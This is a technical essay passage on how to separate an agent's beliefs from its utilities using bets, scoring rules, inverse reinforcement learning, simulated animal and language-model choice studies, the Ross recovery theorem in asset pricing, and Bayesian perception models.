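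Once we know the prior, ordinary bets reveal the utilities. Suppose the wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. If a dollar were worth the same to her either way, she would have to give him a 90% chance of recovery. But she gives him 10%, so a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. We wouldn't expect so large a ratio from a real person, and an experimenter who found one might reasonably suspect that the proxy was wrong.

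### Asking for the belief

It would be simpler to ask the wife what she thinks. If we don't pay her, she has no financial reason to mislead us, but also none to think carefully or to admit something painful. Economists therefore prefer to pay people more for more accurate answers.

Their most popular method is the *quadratic scoring rule*, which pays a fixed amount minus a penalty proportional to the square of the error. For example, we ask Rosa for a probability of rain, $r$, and pay her $100-100(1-r)^2$ dollars if it rains and $100-100r^2$ if it doesn't. She would do best by reporting exactly what she believes if a dollar were worth the same to her in both cases, but she values a dollar three times as much when it rains.

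| Rosa's report | Payment in rain | Payment in dry weather | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (honest) | 43.75 | 93.75 | $0.25\times 3\times 43.75+0.75\times 93.75=103.1$ |
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | $0.25\times 3\times 75+0.75\times 75=112.5$ |

She does best by reporting 0.5, the same figure that we would have inferred from her bets. In general, if the agent believes the first state has probability $p$, and a dollar is worth $\gamma_1$ there and $\gamma_2$ in the other state, the best report is

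$$r=\frac{p\,\gamma_1}{p\,\gamma_1+(1-p)\,\gamma_2}.$$

Tsakas explains why more careful payment schemes don't help. Each report determines what the agent is paid in each state, so choosing a report is choosing an act, and the observer learns nothing from it that bets couldn't reveal. Some schemes pay in chances to win a fixed prize so that people who dislike risk will also answer honestly, but the prize can still be worth more in one state than in another.

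The answers go wrong only when the state changes what the payment is worth to the person. If Rosa hated rain but valued a dollar equally in all weather, she would answer honestly. But even someone with no feelings about the state can give distorted answers. A risk-averse investor who owns houses will value an extra dollar more if house prices fall. If we pay for the forecast, the investor will therefore exaggerate the chance of a fall.

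In 1999, Karni proposed correcting the answers by offering larger and larger prizes. If money can give only limited utility in each state, the agent's choices come closer to revealing its beliefs as the prizes grow. Tsakas objects that an experimenter would have to pay enormous sums or use imaginary prizes.

Another approach is to ask about utilities instead of beliefs. In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind suggested asking people what they would choose if they knew the probabilities. Rosa might say that she would take a rain ticket over a dry ticket whenever the chance of rain was above 0.25. Because we set the probability, her answer can only reflect her utilities, and it shows that a dollar is worth three times as much to her in rain as in dry weather. Her real bets then give a prior of 0.25 for rain. But Rosa has to imagine accurately what she would choose, and we can't test her answer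 with real money because nobody can set tomorrow's chance of rain.

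## Estimating beliefs and rewards together from sequential behaviour

Researchers who study animals, drivers or computer programs often can't offer them special bets or ask what they believe. But the researchers may have a long record of what an agent did and what happened next. They can build a model of the agent with unknown beliefs and rewards, and look for the combination of the two that best explains the record.

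Most methods for estimating beliefs and rewards together come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its policy. In 1964, before the field had that name, the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether observing a controller's optimal policy could reveal the costs it minimises. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains that copying the policy isn't enough, because an observer who can only imitate an agent can't predict what it will do when its environment changes.

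With a long enough record, an observer can estimate the agent's policy by counting how often it takes each action in each situation. Counting how often each action leads to each new situation also lets the observer estimate the real *dynamics*, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. The usual assumption is that the agent believes these same dynamics. This is plausible if the agent has long experience of its environment, but the observer can't confirm it from the policy.

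### Many rewards for one policy

An agent that always takes the best action reveals very little about its rewards, so Cao and colleagues study an agent that sometimes takes worse ones. At each step, it receives a reward $f(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is $\lambda$ times the *entropy* of its choice, which is higher when it spreads its probability more evenly over the actions. The best policy for this agent is

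$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

$V(s)$ is the value of being in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there. $Q(s,a)$ equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent expects to end up, $f(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$, where $T$ stands for the dynamics and $\gamma$ for the discount factor. If we take logarithms and rearrange, we get

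$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

Suppose the observer knows everything on the right-hand side except $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function $v$ put in place of $V$, the formula gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. This works because, with this reward, taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is worth $v(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. An agent with these values chooses $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, and the situation is then worth $v(s)$ to it, as we assumed.

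With $n$ situations and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation sum to one. This leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for each value of $v$. The economists Magnac and Thesmar published a similar result in 2002 for a different model of random choice.

For example, suppose Priya decides every week whether to exercise. She does so in half of all weeks, whether or not she is fit at the time. Exercise costs her $c$ units of utility, and being fit is worth $B$ units a week. She believes that exercising raises her chance of being fit next week by $d$, whatever shape she is in now. If her discount factor is 0.9, then

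$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(\text{exercise})}{\pi(\text{rest})}=0.9\,d\,B-c.$$

She is equally likely to do either, so the left side is zero and $c=0.9\,d\,B$. Here are some of the people she could be.

| Believed effect of exercise on the chance of being fit | Weekly benefit of being fit | Cost of exercising |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 20 | 9 |
| +0.1 | 20 | 1.8 |
| +0.1 | 100 | 9 |
| −0.5 | 20 | −9 |

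The top two rows show the freedom that Cao and colleagues describe. Even if we know that exercise raises Priya's chance of being fit by 0.5, and that she knows this too, she may hate exercise and badly want to be fit, or she may care about neither. Some widely used methods in effect choose a constant $v$, which Cao and colleagues describe as tacitly assuming that the agent is short-sighted. These methods would put Priya in the top row.

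The other rows change what she believes. The proof works for any dynamics, so we can put different believed dynamics $T'$ into the formula and get another reward function that fits equally well:

$$f'(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T'(s'\mid s,a)v(s').$$

In the bottom row, for instance, Priya enjoys exercise but thinks it will injure her. We have more freedom here than when we redefined beliefs and utilities history by history, because the new beliefs and rewards only have to reproduce one policy, not the ranking of all policies. The new rewards also stay bounded, even if the agent's beliefs about the distant future are completely wrong.

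### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues show how to recover the rewards if both the observer and the agent know the dynamics. One way is to watch two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors. Many reward functions fit either agent's policy alone, but usually only one fits both, up to an added constant.

Suppose Priya has a twin with the same rewards and beliefs but a discount factor of 0.5. The twin exercises in 27% of weeks. If $\lambda$ is 4, this means that exercising is worth 4 units less to the twin than resting:

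$$0.5\,d\,B-c=-4.$$

For Priya, $0.9\,d\,B-c=0$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.4\,d\,B=4$, so $d\,B=10$ and $c=9$. If both sisters correctly believe that exercise raises the chance of being fit by 0.5, the benefit of being fit is 20. If they believe it raises the chance by only 0.1, the benefit is 100. Comparing the sisters lets us separate the cost of exercise now from its expected benefit later, but not the probability from the utility within that expected benefit.

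Two other methods in the same paper work in a similar way. If there is a known deadline and the rewards don't change over time, Priya's behaviour in the last week reveals $c$, because exercising that week can't benefit her later. Her behaviour in earlier weeks then reveals $d\,B$. If we assume instead that rewards depend only on the situation and not on the action, $c$ is zero and a single policy gives $d\,B$. In both cases we still need to know her beliefs to find $B$.

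The observer can also watch the same agent in two environments. Suppose Priya moves to a town with worse facilities, where exercise raises her chance of being fit by only 0.25. If she knows this, exercising is now worth $0.9\times 0.25\times 20-9=-4.5$, and she exercises in about 25% of weeks. An observer who knows the effect in both towns, and knows that Priya knows it too, can work out that $B=20$ and $c=9$.

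Now suppose she doesn't realise that anything has changed, and goes on exercising in half of all weeks. An observer who assumes she is well informed must explain why a much weaker effect hasn't discouraged her. The equations $0.45B-c=0$ and $0.225B-c=0$ have only one solution, $B=c=0$, which means she cares about neither fitness nor effort. If she does notice the change but thinks exercise is a fifth as effective as it really is in both towns, the observer will conclude that $B=20$ when it is 100.

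The theorem for two environments therefore needs to describe the environments as the agent sees them. It also requires these believed environments to differ enough. The precise condition is that no two functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ satisfy

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\tilde w(s')$$

for every situation and action unless at least one of them is constant. Each side is the part of the reward formula that we can vary without changing the policy, so the condition stops us from making the same change to the rewards in both environments. If the environments barely differ, the condition may hold but small errors in the measured policies will cause large errors in the rewards. The rewards must also depend only on the situation and the action. If they can depend on where the action leads, potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged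 in every environment.

We could get around the problem of Priya's beliefs by observing her in some environments where we know them. Suppose a clinic offers her two exercise programmes and tells her the success rate of each, and she trusts the clinic. We could infer $B$ and $c$ from her choices there, and then infer $d$ from her behaviour at home. Using lotteries with stated chances to measure utility relies on the same idea. The method depends on Priya feeling the same about exercise and fitness in both places.

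### Fitting a forager's beliefs and costs

Neuroscientists who study animals want to infer both what the animal believes and what it wants, usually from its behaviour in only one environment. They make the problem manageable by allowing only a few parameters to vary.

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulate an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and each box displays a colour that is an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. The animal can press a button to open a box, move between the boxes, or rest in the middle. This task is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The animal doesn't know which boxes contain food, so it has to estimate the probability that each one does, update these estimates when it sees a colour or opens a box, and use them to plan.

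The simulated animal is wrong about how the boxes work. In each time step, food appears in the first box with probability 0.15 if the box is empty, and disappears with probability 0.05 if the box has food in it. The animal thinks these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. On a scale where food is worth 1 to the animal, resting is worth 0.2, pressing the button is worth −0.3, and each step of travel is worth −0.2.

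The observer sees the colours, the food the animal finds and its actions over 5,000 time steps. An algorithm uses its current estimates of the animal's assumptions and costs to infer what the animal probably believed at each moment, adjusts those estimates to make the animal's actions more probable, and repeats both steps. Wu and colleagues recovered values close to the true ones and could follow the animal's changing beliefs about each box.

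The fitted model still overestimated how often the animal believed food appeared and underestimated how often it believed food disappeared. An animal with such optimistic beliefs would open the boxes more often, but the model offset this by also overestimating the cost of pressing the button. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second animal with these slightly wrong values, it behaved almost exactly like the first, choosing each action about as often, spending about as much time in each place, and waiting about as long between presses. They attribute the errors to limited data and expect them to shrink with more.

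More data can help here because we assume that food is always worth 1. If the value of food could vary with the time since the animal last opened the box, we could explain the same behaviour without any mistaken beliefs. Suppose for simplicity that the colours carry no information. The next table shows what food in the first box would have to be worth to an animal that knew the true rates but acted like the mistaken one.

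| Steps since the box was last opened | Chance of food, according to the mistaken animal | True chance of food | Value of food that gives the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The product of the true chance and the new value equals the mistaken animal's chance in every row, and opening a box leaves it empty whether or not there was food inside. Both animals will therefore press at the same times, however long we watch. The behaviour doesn't rule out that food loses its appeal in exactly this way, though we may find that hard to believe. As in Savage's theory, we can infer the beliefs only because we assume that the same outcome always has the same value.

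The model also assumes that the animal understands the structure of the task and that the observer sees the same evidence as the animal. Without the second assumption, we couldn't tell whether an animal that ignored a box thought food was unlikely or hadn't seen the colour.

Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, relax this assumption. They acknowledge that inferring both the dynamics an agent assumes and its rewards is generally ill-posed, but say that a sufficiently constrained model can solve the problem. Their simulated agents steer through a virtual world towards a "firefly" that flashes briefly and vanishes. An agent earns a reward if it stops close enough to the firefly, but it has only a noisy sense of how far it has moved. The observer sees the agent's movements but not what it senses, so the observer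 assumes that the agent sensed whatever was most likely given its true position.

Daptardar and colleagues first train a neural network to give a good policy for every combination of assumptions that an agent might make. They then search for the combination that makes the observed actions most probable. In almost all the one-dimensional tests, the true values lay within the 95% confidence intervals, and the method also recovered the agents' assumptions in two dimensions. The framework allows for unknown rewards, but these simulations don't test whether we can separate beliefs from rewards. The fitted parameters that the paper describes cover only the agent's beliefs about how strongly its controls affect its movement and how much random error to expect.

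### Weighing explanations of a detour

We can give every combination of beliefs and utilities a probability and update it as we watch the agent, instead of looking for the single best fit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for people who may be misinformed about their options.

In one example, someone walks through a small town and ends up at a vegetarian café, but takes a longer route than necessary. The short route passes a donut shop, so she may have been avoiding temptation. But the long route passes a noodle shop that is closed today, so she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

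The model starts by assigning equal probability to every combination of beliefs, utilities and other traits within certain limits, then weights each combination by how well it explains the route. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, the route makes most sense if she likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of whether she likes them. Her belief and her taste, which were independent in the analyst's initial probabilities, therefore become dependent once we have seen where she walked.

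The answer can depend heavily on those initial probabilities. Suppose that half of all diners like noodles best and, independently, half think the shop is open. Someone who likes noodles best and thinks the shop is open always takes the long route, and anyone else takes it one time in five. After seeing a diner take the long route, we should be 63% confident that she likes noodles best and thought the shop was open. If only one diner in ten likes noodles best, that figure falls to 21%.

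Further observation would help to decide between these explanations. If she was mistaken about the noodle shop, she now knows that it is closed and has no reason to go that way tomorrow, whereas if she was avoiding donuts, she will take the long route again. But we may still not learn how much she likes noodles. Someone who loves them and thinks the shop is probably closed may take the same detours as someone who likes them moderately and thinks it is probably open. When two explanations predict every action equally well, their relative probabilities stay at whatever the analyst assumed, however much data we collect. The calculation still produces a precise probability for each, which a reader could easily mistake for something learned from the behaviour.

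Evans and colleagues defend their model by comparing it with human judgement. They showed people similar routes and asked them to explain the walker's choices. In the first experiment, 120 participants who knew that the walker was well informed about the restaurants rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the long route, in line with the model. This is good evidence that the model is built on assumptions people also make, but weaker evidence that those assumptions are true, since many people can make the same mistake. The model also allows the walker's impatience to conflict with her own plans, which makes still more explanations possible.

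### Insurance claims and urns

In his July 2026 study, Helzner applied the noisy-choice model from his simulations to real choices by two 2024 language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wanted to measure how reliably their choices followed expected utility (the parameter $\alpha$), not to learn their beliefs or utilities, but his results show how little such choices reveal about either.

In one task, the language model chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. The three possible outcomes were that neither, one or both of two investigators would agree that the claim deserved it. In the other, the model chose between gambles on urns that paid between 0 and 3 dollars, and the odds were unclear for some urns. Each task had 30 items, and the model chose from two, three or four of them at a time. Helzner ran every task at five settings of the *sampling temperature*,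 which controls how randomly the model picks its words. He collected about 300 choices at each setting, or about 6,000 in total, and varied the order of the options because earlier runs had shown that position affected the choice.

The language model wrote a short assessment of each item. Another program turned this text into 32 numbers, which the statistical model used to estimate the probability of each outcome. The language model then chose between the items based on its assessments.

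The table gives the estimated change in $\alpha$ for each unit of temperature, with 90% intervals.

| | Insurance claims | Urns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o became less consistent as the temperature rose. On the urns, its estimated $\alpha$ fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. The probability of a downward trend was 98% on the urns and 99% on the insurance claims. For Claude the probabilities were only 56% and 77%, but temperature may still have had an effect. Helzner calculated that the insurance study could reliably detect a slope for Claude only if it was steeper than about 36, so it would probably have missed one as steep as GPT-4o's. The probability that GPT-4o's slope was steeper than Claude's on the insurance claims was 82%.

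These choices don't separate beliefs from utilities because the model's choices depend only on expected utility, and different combinations of beliefs and utilities can give the same expected utility. Suppose an insurance claim has a utility of 1 if both investigators agree, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. If the probabilities of these outcomes are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the expected utility is $0.4\times 1+0.4\times 0.5=0.6$. If agreement by one investigator has a utility of only 0.25, probabilities of 0.53, 0.27 and 0.2 also give 0.6 after rounding.

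In Helzner's simulations, the trade between beliefs and utilities was limited because the same rule turned features into probabilities for all 15 options, each described by five features. The rule had only ten adjustable weights, while the options gave up to 14 independent differences in expected utility, so changing the weights to compensate for a new utility would work better for some options than others. Helzner checked 20 sets of weights and found that a small change in the weights would always alter some choice probability, so unlimited data could in principle detect it. In practice, 25 or 50 choices were too few to separate beliefs from utilities, but they were enough to estimate $\alpha$ quite well. Doubling the number of choices from 25 to 50 reduced the typical error in $\alpha$ by 27%.

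In the study of language models, nothing limits how far changes in the probabilities can offset changes in the utilities. There are more features than items, so the rule can assign any probabilities to each item. It has 64 adjustable weights for the insurance claims and 96 for the urns, but 30 items give at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. Helzner concludes that no amount of data from this design could determine the weights. The choices alone don't determine the utilities either, because whatever value between 0 and 1 we give to agreement by one investigator, we can find probabilities for every claim that leave its expected utility unchanged. Adding lotteries with stated chances would in principle determine the utilities, but it wouldn't determine the probabilities, since each claim has two independent probabilities and only one expected utility.

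This also affects how we should interpret $\alpha$. With such flexible beliefs, we can always double $\alpha$ and offset this by choosing probabilities that halve every difference in expected utility between the items. The estimates of $\alpha$ are therefore precise partly because the analyst's initial assumptions make some beliefs more probable than others. Helzner acknowledges that their precision depends on these assumptions and on the design. He shows that the pattern in the table holds under several starting assumptions about $\alpha$, but this doesn't test the assumptions about beliefs. GPT-4o may have followed expected utility less reliably at high temperatures, or its assessments may have made the options look more alike, so that it had less reason to prefer any of them.

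The urns raise a similar problem. Many people avoid gambles with unclear odds, even when they have no reason to think the odds are bad. If a language model did this, the analysis could fit its choices equally well by describing it as pessimistic about those urns. Helzner therefore draws no conclusion about whether either model dislikes unclear odds.

A standard statistical check wouldn't have revealed any of this. Helzner repeatedly chose parameters at random, simulated choices from them, and tested whether the estimates were calibrated, meaning that a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. The simulated models passed for beliefs, utilities and $\alpha$. But an interval can pass this test even if it is nearly as wide as it was before we saw any choices.

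### Recovering beliefs from known rewards

If we know the rewards, we can try to solve for the beliefs instead. For Priya, this is easy. If her reward is 20 for being fit and −9 for exercising, then $0.9\times d\times 20=9$, so she must think that exercise raises her chance of being fit by 0.5. With more possible results, one policy isn't enough to determine her beliefs, because many combinations of probabilities give the same expected value.

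In the draft paper *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Richardson and Foerster study programs that learn by trial and error how valuable each action is, without building an explicit model of their environment. These learned values are the $Q(s,a)$ in the formula for Priya's kind of agent. They depend on both the dynamics and the rewards, so if we know the rewards, we may be able to infer the dynamics from the values.

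Suppose an action may lead to any of three places, which are worth 10, 4 and 0 to the program, counting everything it expects to gain afterwards. The program will value the action at 4 if it always leads to the second place, but also if it leads to the first 40% of the time and the third 60% of the time. Suppose the program has also learned values for another goal, for which the three places are worth 0, 10 and 0. For that goal, it will value the action at 10 in the first case and at 0 in the second.

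Each goal gives one equation for the unknown probabilities. Letcher and colleagues prove that if there are as many sufficiently different goals as places, we can almost always solve the equations. If the result of every action is certain, one goal is enough as long as no two places have the same value, because we only have to find the place whose value matches that of the action. If a program is rewarded only for reaching one place, several other places may have the same value, and we then can't tell which of them an action leads to.

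Small errors in the learned values can leave the inferred probabilities nearly correct. If each goal is to reach one place and the program follows the same policy throughout, a total error of 0.01 in an action's values causes a total error of at most about 0.04 in that action's probabilities. But the method requires access to the program's internal values, and behaviour reveals much less. A robot crossing a frozen lake may take the same path whether it estimates its chance of slipping at 1% or 5%.

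According to Letcher and colleagues, Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that a policy alone can be enough if the agent is good at pursuing goals with several steps in a given order, but not if the goals have no such steps. To see how the extra steps might help, we can give the robot two ways to succeed. It can turn left and then cross the ice safely at least eight times out of ten, or turn right and then slip at least three times out of ten. Its first turn shows which outcome it thinks is more likely, and by changing the numbers we can narrow down the probability it assigns to slipping.

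This works because we set the robot's goal, so we know what it wants. If it also dislikes slipping for its own sake, it may turn left even when it expects to slip three times or more, and we will conclude that it trusts the ice more than it does.

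## Splitting the product in asset prices and in perception experiments

Investors trade contracts that pay more in some circumstances than in others, and the prices of these contracts combine probability with utility just as Rosa's bets on rain do. The *state price* $q_s$ is what investors will pay today for a dollar that they receive only in state $s$. If we treat the whole market as one investor, as economists often do, then

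$$q_s=\delta\,p_s\,\frac{v_s}{v_0}.$$

The discount factor $\delta$ accounts for the wait, and $p_s$ is the probability the investor assigns to the state. An extra dollar is worth $v_s$ to the investor in that state and $v_0$ today.

Suppose the economy is booming, and next year it will be in either a boom or a slump. A dollar payable next year only in a boom costs 81 cents, and one payable only in a slump costs 18 cents. At least two different markets could produce these prices.

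| | Fearful market | Market that values money more in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a slump | 0.182 | 0.1 |
| Value of a dollar in a slump, relative to a boom | 1 | 2 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Price of a dollar in a boom | $0.99\times 0.818\times 1=0.81$ | $0.9\times 0.9\times 1=0.81$ |
| Price of a dollar in a slump | $0.99\times 0.182\times 1=0.18$ | $0.9\times 0.1\times 2=0.18$ |

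We get the fearful market's probabilities by dividing each price by the sum of the two. Economists call the results *risk-neutral probabilities*. We would infer these probabilities if we assumed, as people who use Savage's method do, that a dollar is worth the same in every state. Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, finds that a 25% fall in American share prices within a month has a higher risk-neutral probability than past returns suggest. Either investors expect crashes to be more frequent than they have been in the past, or they will pay a lot to insure against them.

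For some purposes we may not need to separate probability from utility. *Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) quotes a 2012 speech in which Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, recommended that policymakers use risk-neutral probabilities. Someone deciding on investors' behalf may well want to give extra weight to the states in which investors most need money. But we can't tell from these probabilities how likely investors think a slump is.

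We can calculate state prices from the prices of *call options*, which give their owner the right to buy something at a fixed price. Suppose a share index always ends on a whole number, and an investor buys one call option at a fixed price of 99 and one at 101, and sells two at 100. Together, these options pay one dollar if the index ends at 100 and nothing otherwise, so their net cost is the state price for 100.

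### Ross's recovery theorem

Ross separates probability from utility by using prices from more than one starting point. Suppose we also know what investors would pay if the economy were already in a slump: 9 cents for a dollar payable next year only in a boom, and 72 cents for one payable only in a slump. Let $q_{ij}$ be the price in state $i$ of a dollar payable next year in state $j$, and $p_{ij}$ the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$. Ross assumes that

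$$q_{ij}=\delta\,p_{ij}\,\frac{v_j}{v_i}.$$

The ratio $q_{ij}/p_{ij}$, the price per unit of probability, is the *pricing kernel*. Ross calls a kernel of this form *transition independent*. A dollar may be worth more in a slump than in a boom, but its value can depend only on the current state, not on how the economy got there. The discount factor must also be the same in every state.

The probabilities of moving from any given state must add up to one. If we solve the equation for $p_{ij}$ and add over $j$, we get

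$$\sum_j q_{ij}\,\frac{1}{v_j}=\delta\,\frac{1}{v_i}.$$

Writing $z_j$ for $1/v_j$ turns this into $Qz=\delta z$, where $Q$ is the table of prices. So $z$ is an *eigenvector* of $Q$, a list of numbers that $Q$ only rescales. In our example, we can set $z$ to 1 in a boom and write $z$ for its value in a slump:

$$0.81+0.18z=\delta,\qquad 0.09+0.72z=\delta z.$$

Eliminating $\delta$ gives $2z^2+z-1=0$, whose solutions are $\tfrac12$ and $-1$. Investors want money in both states, so $z$ must be positive, which gives $z=\tfrac12$. A dollar is worth twice as much in a slump as in a boom, and $\delta$ is 0.9. The probability of a slump next year is $0.18/(0.9\times 2)=0.1$ if this year is a boom and $0.72/0.9=0.8$ if it is a slump.

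With more states, the equations are harder to solve, but the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees exactly one positive eigenvector, up to scale. The only further condition is that the economy can get from any state to any other, possibly in several steps. Ross can therefore infer one set of probabilities without any record of past returns.

This works, like the calculation of Marta's prior from her choices about effort, because several sets of probabilities must each add up to one. If we described our market as fearful, with a dollar worth the same in both states, its discount factor would have to be $0.81+0.18=0.99$ in a boom and $0.09+0.72=0.81$ in a slump, which Ross's assumption rules out.

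But these sums are also the prices of a guaranteed dollar next year, which determine the interest rate. Ross proves that if the interest rate were the same in every state, the fearful description would satisfy his assumption and his theorem would select it. In *The Ross Recovery Theorem and The Term Structure of Interest Rates* (Mu, 2022), the recovered probabilities remain close to the risk-neutral ones even in an example with market interest rates.

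Ross tried his method on 27 April 2011 prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He divided the possible levels of the index into 11 states. Option data give prices only from the market's current state, so he estimated prices from the other states by treating each longer-term price as the result of a chain of three-month moves.

A contract paying one dollar in six months only if the market was in the lowest state, a fall of more than 32%, cost 2.3 cents. The method split this price into a 1.2% probability of such a fall and the value of a dollar after it, nearly twice that of a dollar today. When Ross drew random samples from the monthly returns of 1960 to 2010, a fall this large occurred only 0.08% of the time. He also recovered an expected return of about 6% a year, compared with a historical average of about 10%.

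Ross presents these figures as an illustration, and some of his results suggest that we shouldn't rely on them. He estimated a discount factor of 1.0018 per quarter, which would mean that investors slightly prefer a dollar in three months to a dollar now. Monthly data gave a more sensible 0.9977. He takes the difference as a warning of how sensitive the estimates are.

The method can also fail when the economy grows instead of returning to the same states. Suppose the economy moves one step up or down each year without limit. At every level, a dollar payable after a step up costs 45 cents and a dollar payable after a step down costs 50 cents. If each step up divides the value of a dollar by $k$, the probabilities add up to one when

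$$0.45k+\frac{0.5}{k}=\delta.$$

Every positive $k$ gives a solution, and each has a different probability of growth.

| $k$ | Discount factor | Probability of a step up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.985 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1.25 | 0.963 | 0.58 |

Ross finds the same problem in a standard model of smooth growth. In a model without growth, the method recovered the correct probabilities once he cut off the extreme outcomes to get a finite list of states. But he points out that the cut-off in effect makes a dollar equally valuable in all the states beyond it. He suggests checking whether the answer changes when the cut-off moves.

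### Caution that looks like pessimism

*Positive Eigenfunctions of Markovian Pricing Operators* (2014) describes how mathematicians have extended the theorem to some economies with a continuous range of states. Borovička and colleagues accept that these extensions can give a unique answer, but they doubt that it matches what investors believe. The answer depends on Ross's assumption about the pricing kernel, which they show fails in models that economists often use.

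In some of these models, shocks to consumption are permanent. If a slump makes everyone permanently poorer, an extra dollar is worth more in all later years, including booms. Its value then depends on how many slumps there have been as well as on the current state.

In others, investors have *recursive preferences*, so a slump is bad for them partly because it makes later years look worse. Suppose such an investor in our example consumes half as much in a slump as in a boom, and has a discount factor of 0.9 and a coefficient of risk aversion of about 5. According to a formula from Borovička and colleagues, this investor would set the same four prices while thinking slumps much less likely than the recovery theorem suggests.

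| | Probability of a slump next year, in a boom | Probability of a slump next year, in a slump | Value next year of a dollar in a slump, relative to a boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral probabilities | 18% | 89% | 1 |
| Ross's recovery theorem | 10% | 80% | 2 |
| Investor with recursive preferences | 5% | 67% | 4 |

Ross says in a footnote that recursive preferences also satisfy his assumption, but this investor's don't. Under that assumption, the kernel should equal $\delta$ whenever the state stays the same, because $v_j/v_i$ is then 1. For this investor, the kernel is $0.81/0.947=0.855$ when a boom continues and $0.72/0.667=1.08$ when a slump continues.

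Borovička and colleagues call the recovered probabilities *long-term risk-neutral* because they make investors look as though they want no reward for taking risks in the distant future. Ordinary risk-neutral probabilities do the same for risks over the next period. If investors do want a reward for long-term risk, the recovered probabilities make their caution look like pessimism.

To see how large the error could be, Borovička and colleagues studied a well-known model in which the growth rate of consumption and its volatility change slowly. The investor has recursive preferences and a risk aversion of 10. The recovered probabilities implied lower growth and higher volatility than the true ones, and were very similar to the risk-neutral ones. They acknowledge that this shows only that the error could be large, since they didn't measure it in real markets.

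Assuming that all shocks eventually fade might save the theorem, but it is hard to tell from data whether a shock is permanent or fades very slowly. Borovička and colleagues argue that when shocks fade slowly enough, many different solutions almost satisfy the eigenvector equation, so the theorem's unique answer may be hard to find in practice.

The evidence from real prices is also discouraging. In *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?*, Jackwerth and Menner (2020) recovered probabilities from the S&P 500 and found them incompatible with later returns. The probabilities failed to predict either the returns or how much they varied. Adding economically reasonable constraints made the results worse. In a 2017 draft with the same title, they suggested that the poor results were partly caused by numerical instability.

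Poor predictions undermine Ross's hope that we could use the recovered probabilities as forecasts. The probabilities could still match what investors believed, because investors can be wrong. We could instead assume, as is usual in inverse reinforcement learning, that beliefs match the historical frequencies. We could then infer the kernel from prices, but we couldn't test whether investors make systematic mistakes.

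### Priors and costs in perception

Psychologists often explain people's judgements of time, distance or direction by treating them as Bayesian estimates. Someone gets a noisy impression $x$ of a quantity $s$ and responds with an estimate $e$. A Bayesian chooses the estimate that minimises

$$\sum_s L(x\mid s)\,p(s)\,C(e,s),$$

where $L(x\mid s)$ is the probability of the impression if the true quantity is $s$, $p(s)$ is the prior, and $C(e,s)$ is the cost of responding $e$. As in the engineer's estimate of a beam's strength, the prior and the cost enter only through their product, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

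Suppose you hear two beeps and have to reproduce the interval between them, which is either 600 or 800 milliseconds. You lose points in proportion to the square of your error, at a penalty rate that may differ between the two intervals. Your best response is an average of the two intervals, each weighted by the product of its likelihood, prior and penalty rate. Here are two versions of the task.

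| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intervals that are long | 50% | 75% |
| Penalty rate for long intervals, relative to short ones | 3 | 1 |
| Prior times penalty rate for long intervals, relative to short ones | 3 | 3 |
| Best response if the impression fits both intervals equally well | 750 ms | 750 ms |
| Best response if the impression is twice as likely after a short interval | 720 ms | 720 ms |

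A psychologist who assumed equal penalties would conclude that someone trained on version A expected three long intervals for every short one. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) note in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* that Bayesian models of perception and action very often make a similar assumption, that costs grow with the square of the error, although several earlier studies suggested otherwise. They find that people's costs also include effort. If waiting is tiring, for example, people may respond early and appear to expect short intervals.

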